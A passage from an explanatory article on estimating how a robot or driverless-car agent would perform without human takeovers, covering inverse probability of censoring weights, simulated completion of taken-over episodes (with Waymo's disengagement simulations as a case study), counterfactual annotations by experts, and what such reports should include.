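| Second | 855 | 255 | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Third | 540 | 140 | 400 | 20 | 5% |

The chance of completing all three stretches unaided is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.81, so the robot alone would fail on about 19% of trips. This product is a simple form of the Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard tool of survival analysis. Dividing the 125 failures by all 1,000 trips gives 12.5%. Deleting the trips with takeovers gives 25%, which is too high because many of those trips had gone well until a late takeover. Counting takeovers as failures gives 62%.

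The calculation assumes that, within each stretch, the trips that were taken over would have gone like the others. This assumption fails when overseers react to what the robot is about to do. At the kerb with g = 0.9, the 14 visits without a takeover contain ten Waits and four Pushes. If we use them to represent all 50 visits, the agent's estimated value is 0.51 instead of 0.0.

The remedy is to compare each surviving step with the censored steps that had the same state and the same proposed action. If the overseer stops 90% of Pushes, each surviving Push has to represent ten. This leads to the simpler weights mentioned earlier, 0 for human-controlled steps and 1 / (1 − g(s,a)) for the agent's own. Over an episode, the weights multiply, and the estimate is the average over all episodes of

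Σ_t A_t r_t / [(1 − g_0)(1 − g_1) … (1 − g_t)],

where g_t is the gate's value at step t, and A_t is 1 if no takeover has happened up to and including step t, and 0 otherwise. Rewards earned before a takeover still count. Statisticians call this inverse probability of censoring weighting.

At g = 0.9, these weights recover the true value of 0.0, as before. In the version where half of the Pushes succeed, the successes and failures among the surviving Pushes cancel out, and the estimate is 0.4, which is also correct. At g = 1, no Push survives, and the weights give 0.4 in both versions.

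### How this differs from weighting every executed action

The weights π/μ from the earlier section on importance weighting also recover 0.0 at g = 0.9, but the two methods need different information:

| | Censoring weights | Weights on all executed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Models needed | The gate | The gate and the human policy, or a direct model of μ |
| Agent's action probabilities | Not needed for the logged version | Needed |
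| Steps after a takeover | Unused | Used if the agent might have acted as the human did |
| Variance of one weighted return at the kerb | 4.28 | 4.20 |

To compute censoring weights, we need a log of who was in control at each step, every action the agent proposed (including those the overseer stopped), and anything else the overseer reacted to. Without the stopped proposals, we can't tell directly whether the overseer stops 90% of Pushes or 50% of all actions. We don't need the human's motor commands or the rule for handing control back. To evaluate a newer version of the agent, we would also have to multiply each weight by the ratio of the new action probabilities to the old ones.

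The main drawback is the amount of data needed. If an overseer takes control with probability 0.05 per step, about 36% of 20-step episodes finish without a takeover, but only about one in 28,500 200-step episodes does. A 200-step task that gives its only reward at the end would therefore yield almost no usable returns.

### Finishing the episode in a simulator

We can also estimate the rest of a censored episode directly, instead of using other episodes to represent it. Starting from the recorded state at the takeover, we run the agent's proposed action in a simulator or learned dynamics model and let the agent continue to the end. The episode's return is then the real rewards before the takeover plus the simulated rewards after it. A value function for the agent acting alone can replace the simulated rewards with a single estimate of their sum. Neither method requires a model of the gate.

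If the simulator predicts a reward of q for a Push, the estimate at g = 0.9 is 0.36 + 0.36q. This is correct at q = −1, but rises to 0.18 if the simulator's prediction is too high, at −0.5. The surviving Pushes can correct this error. Each one represents nine stopped Pushes and earned 0.5 less than predicted, so the correction is 4 × 9 × (−0.5) / 100 = −0.18, which brings the estimate back to 0.0. This is the doubly robust idea again, and it requires the gate's stopping probability.

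The simulation has to start with the action the agent proposed. If the log doesn't record that action and the simulator draws a new one from the agent's policy, 20% of the simulated continuations will start with Wait, even though the overseer stepped in only because the agent was about to Push. The estimate would then be 0.14, even with a perfect simulator.

### Waymo's simulated collisions

The most detailed public example comes from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes simulated deployments, in which the company estimates how its system would perform without a driver. One version combines driving on public roads with simulations of what would have happened if the system had stayed in control at each disengagement.

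Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, applied this to 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators behind the wheel. They also included 65,000 miles driven without an operator up to September 2020. They counted every contact, even a pedestrian walking into a stationary car.

| Expected severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
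|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Some risk of injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| An airbag deploys in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| More severe | 0 | 0 |

Of the 47 events, 29 happened only in simulation or would have been worse without the operator. Leaving out the simulations would also make the mix of accident types look different. Fourteen of the 18 actual contacts were rear-end collisions. In most of these, another driver hit a Waymo car that had slowed or stopped, which an operator can do little to prevent. Fourteen of the 15 collisions between crossing or turning vehicles were simulated, because operators had prevented them on the road.

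Schwall and colleagues define a disengagement as any exit from automated mode, and only a tiny fraction were for safety reasons. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in simulation, which implies that there were at least 27,000 of them. Counting each one as a collision would have inflated the collision total more than 500 times.

The total comes to 7.7 contacts per million miles, with a 95% interval of about 5.7 to 10.2 from chance variation alone. The data only weakly limit the rate of severe injuries. None occurred in 6.1 million miles, but the true rate could still be as high as about one every two million miles. Schwall and colleagues say the mileage can't support conclusions about severe events.

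The driverless miles provide a direct but weak check on the rate estimated from supervised driving. At that rate, about 0.5 contacts would be expected in 65,000 miles, and one occurred.

### Other drivers' reactions are modelled too

Waymo's simulation starts from the car's position and motion at the disengagement and runs the driving software on the recorded sensor data. Schwall and colleagues used the version that had been driving, because later versions had been improved using what was learned from these same disengagements. The simulation covers only a few seconds, which limits how far errors can grow.

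This performance is difficult to estimate because other people would have reacted to what the car did. In one of the report's examples, the car begins to brake for a pedestrian who doesn't intend to cross, and the operator takes over and drives on. In simulation, the car keeps braking, and the vehicle behind follows its recorded path and runs into it. In reality, the driver behind would probably have slowed down.

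Schwall and colleagues first check whether the car's simulated path overlaps with anyone's recorded path. If it does, they replace that person's recorded movements with a model of human collision avoidance, in which the person brakes or swerves after a set response time. They calibrated the models on real collisions and near misses, but each model gives one fixed response and doesn't account for how real drivers differ in attention and speed.

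The modelled reactions can thus remove a contact from the count but not add one, because they are applied only to cases with an initial overlap. The paper acknowledges that some cases without an overlap might have become collisions if the other driver had been distracted. If that were true of only one disengagement in a thousand, the total would rise from 47 contacts to at least 74.

A single assumption can also decide the simulated outcome of a serious case. In one case, a car was driving towards the Waymo vehicle in the wrong lane at night. The researchers assumed that the other driver was impaired and would not react, so the simulation ended in a 29 mph impact with the stationary Waymo car. An alert driver might have swerved. The models are proprietary, so it is hard for outsiders to test such assumptions.

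Standard traffic models are a poor substitute. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that ordinary car-following and lane-changing models describe crash-free driving and can't generate realistic dangerous events. In *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), for example, researchers copied a simulated scene, made the leading car brake in the copy and watched how the following car reacted. In a pilot run with a common model's default settings, the cars never made contact because the simulated driver kept such a large gap. The researchers then varied the settings to represent drivers from timid to aggressive.

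Newer work models the run-up to a crash in more detail. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) simulates how people form intentions, notice a risk and respond, and reports that the simulated collisions are closer to those in real crash data. This is useful for building difficult tests, but estimating how the agent would perform without takeovers also requires simulating each reaction as often as it really occurs.

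*TeraSim* (2025) estimates a crash rate entirely in simulation. It gave the open-source driving software Autoware perfect information about its surroundings and found 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the average human rate. The whole figure depends on the simulated traffic, whereas Waymo's simulations start from real road situations.

Other developers follow a similar practice but publish less. According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025*, the company flags every intervention and may replay it virtually to see how the system would have performed, but its account of this practice gives no counts. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Waymo judges the remaining risk before a new deployment, using what Waymo (2025) describes as twelve acceptance criteria. A car without an operator has no takeovers to simulate,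 but Waymo also publishes comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers.

### Asking people what would have happened

Where no good simulator exists, a person can estimate the missing outcome. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, study this with medical treatment in mind. An expert looks at a recorded situation and estimates what the future return would have been if the patient had received a different treatment and the policy under evaluation had made all later decisions. Tang and Wiens call this estimate a counterfactual annotation.

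Adding each annotation to the log as a new case causes bias. Suppose two situations are equally common. One always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, so every policy is worth 0.5. The log has one case of each. If an expert correctly annotates an untaken action in the better situation, that situation appears twice and the estimate rises to 2/3.

Tang and Wiens instead split the weight of each logged case between the executed action and the annotated ones, so that the situation still counts once. They then apply importance weights, using as the denominator how often information about each action appears from either source. If every action is annotated and the split is equal, the estimate for one decision simplifies to

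π(a|s) r + Σ_{b≠a} π(b|s) q_b,

where a is the executed action, r its reward and q_b the annotation for action b. At the kerb with g = 1, an overseer who correctly says that each Push would have earned −1 gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. The agent's overall value is then 0.0, from a log without a single Push.

The estimator is provably unbiased if the annotations are right on average and every action the target policy may take appears in either the log or the annotations. If splitting is equal and the annotations are no noisier than the rewards, its variance for single decisions is never higher than that of ordinary importance weighting.

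They tested the method on a simulator of patients with sepsis, using 50 datasets of 1,000 episodes:

| Method | Typical error | Rank correlation with the true values |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting without annotations | 0.113 | 0.60 |
| Annotations added as new episodes | 0.128 | 0.09 |
| Weight split, correct annotations | 0.013 | 0.995 |
| Weight split, annotations assume the old policy continues | 0.070 | 0.96 |
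| The same, after a correction | 0.028 | 0.98 |

The fourth row matters for takeovers because an overseer who is asked what would have happened after a Push may imagine stepping in a moment later. That answer would again describe the human and agent working as a team, not the agent alone. The question has to specify that nobody helps until the episode ends.

Very noisy annotations did little harm in these tests, and filling in missing ones with a fitted model helped. But a computer generated all the annotations, so the results don't show how well people can predict outcomes. Tang and Wiens call for experiments with human annotators.

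If the takeover log records the actions the agent proposed, we can use a method that takes less work. The stopped action was already sampled from the agent's policy, so the overseer only has to annotate that action, and we don't need importance weights or a gate. If annotating all 36 takeovers is too much work, we can choose 12 at random and count each three times.

Overseers may exaggerate the danger to justify stepping in. If they say that every stopped Push would have failed when half would have succeeded, the estimate is 0.04 instead of 0.4, the same error as scoring every takeover as a failure. One check is to ask them whether Pushes that went ahead would succeed, without revealing the outcomes, and compare their answers with what happened.

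### When the overseer knew more than the log

The censoring weights are invalid when the overseer can see things that the sensors miss. In the variant with cars that only the overseer sees, the estimate is 0.8 instead of 0.0, because every Push that the overseer didn't interrupt was safe. A simulator that starts from the same sensor data also lacks the hidden car, but the overseer's annotation could include it.

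Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, show how much a human's decision can reveal about information the agent can't observe. In their simulation, a physician knew a patient's mood and financial situation, but a computer agent didn't. Even with a full model of the environment, the agent did no better than choosing treatments at random. An agent that could also see the physician's intended treatment did better than any other policy tested, although the physician alone did worse than random. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the human's advice is redundant if it depends only on what the agent can observe.

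We can't measure the hidden difference from the log, but we can calculate how much a difference of a given size would change the estimate. If stopped Pushes would have earned d less on average than the ones that weren't stopped, the true value is lower than the estimate by d times the share of episodes with a stopped Push. In the hidden-car variant, that share is 0.2 and d is 4, so the estimate is 0.8 too high.

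### What to report

A report on autonomous performance should let readers see which part comes from data and which from assumptions:

1. State which version of the agent the estimate describes, who supervised it, and the team's average return and takeover rate.
2. Give the estimate with its method, and the number of surviving examples of the actions that overseers usually stop.
3. Give an interval. Resample whole episodes, refit the gate each time and take the middle 95% of the estimates. If several people supervised, resample people instead, much as *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* does with drivers.
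4. Give the share of the agent's probability for which there are no data, and the bounds that follow from the possible returns.
5. Repeat the estimate with other plausible gates, and with stopped actions that are better or worse than the surviving ones.

For two kerb logs of 1,000 typical episodes each, with returns between −1 and 1, the main entries would be:

| | g = 0.9 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
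| Average return of the team | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| Estimated autonomous value | 0.0 | No single estimate |
| Surviving Pushes | 40 | 0 |
| Share of probability with no data | 0% | 40% |
| Bounds from the possible returns | Not needed | 0.0 to 0.8 |
| 95% interval, for the estimate or the bounds | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.81 |
| Estimate with a gate of 0.87 or 0.93 | 0.09 or −0.17 | Unchanged, as there is no Push to reweight |
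| If stopped Pushes would earn 0.5 more than surviving ones | 0.18 | No surviving Pushes to compare |

At g = 0.9, an error of 0.03 in the gate moves the estimate by more than the sampling interval's half-width of 0.05, so the interval alone would make the result look more certain than it is. Resampling can mislead even more when, by chance, no Push has survived, for example in a short log at g = 0.99. Every resampled log then lacks Pushes too, and the interval is narrow around 0.4. Readers can tell when this has happened from the number of surviving Pushes, printed next to the estimate.
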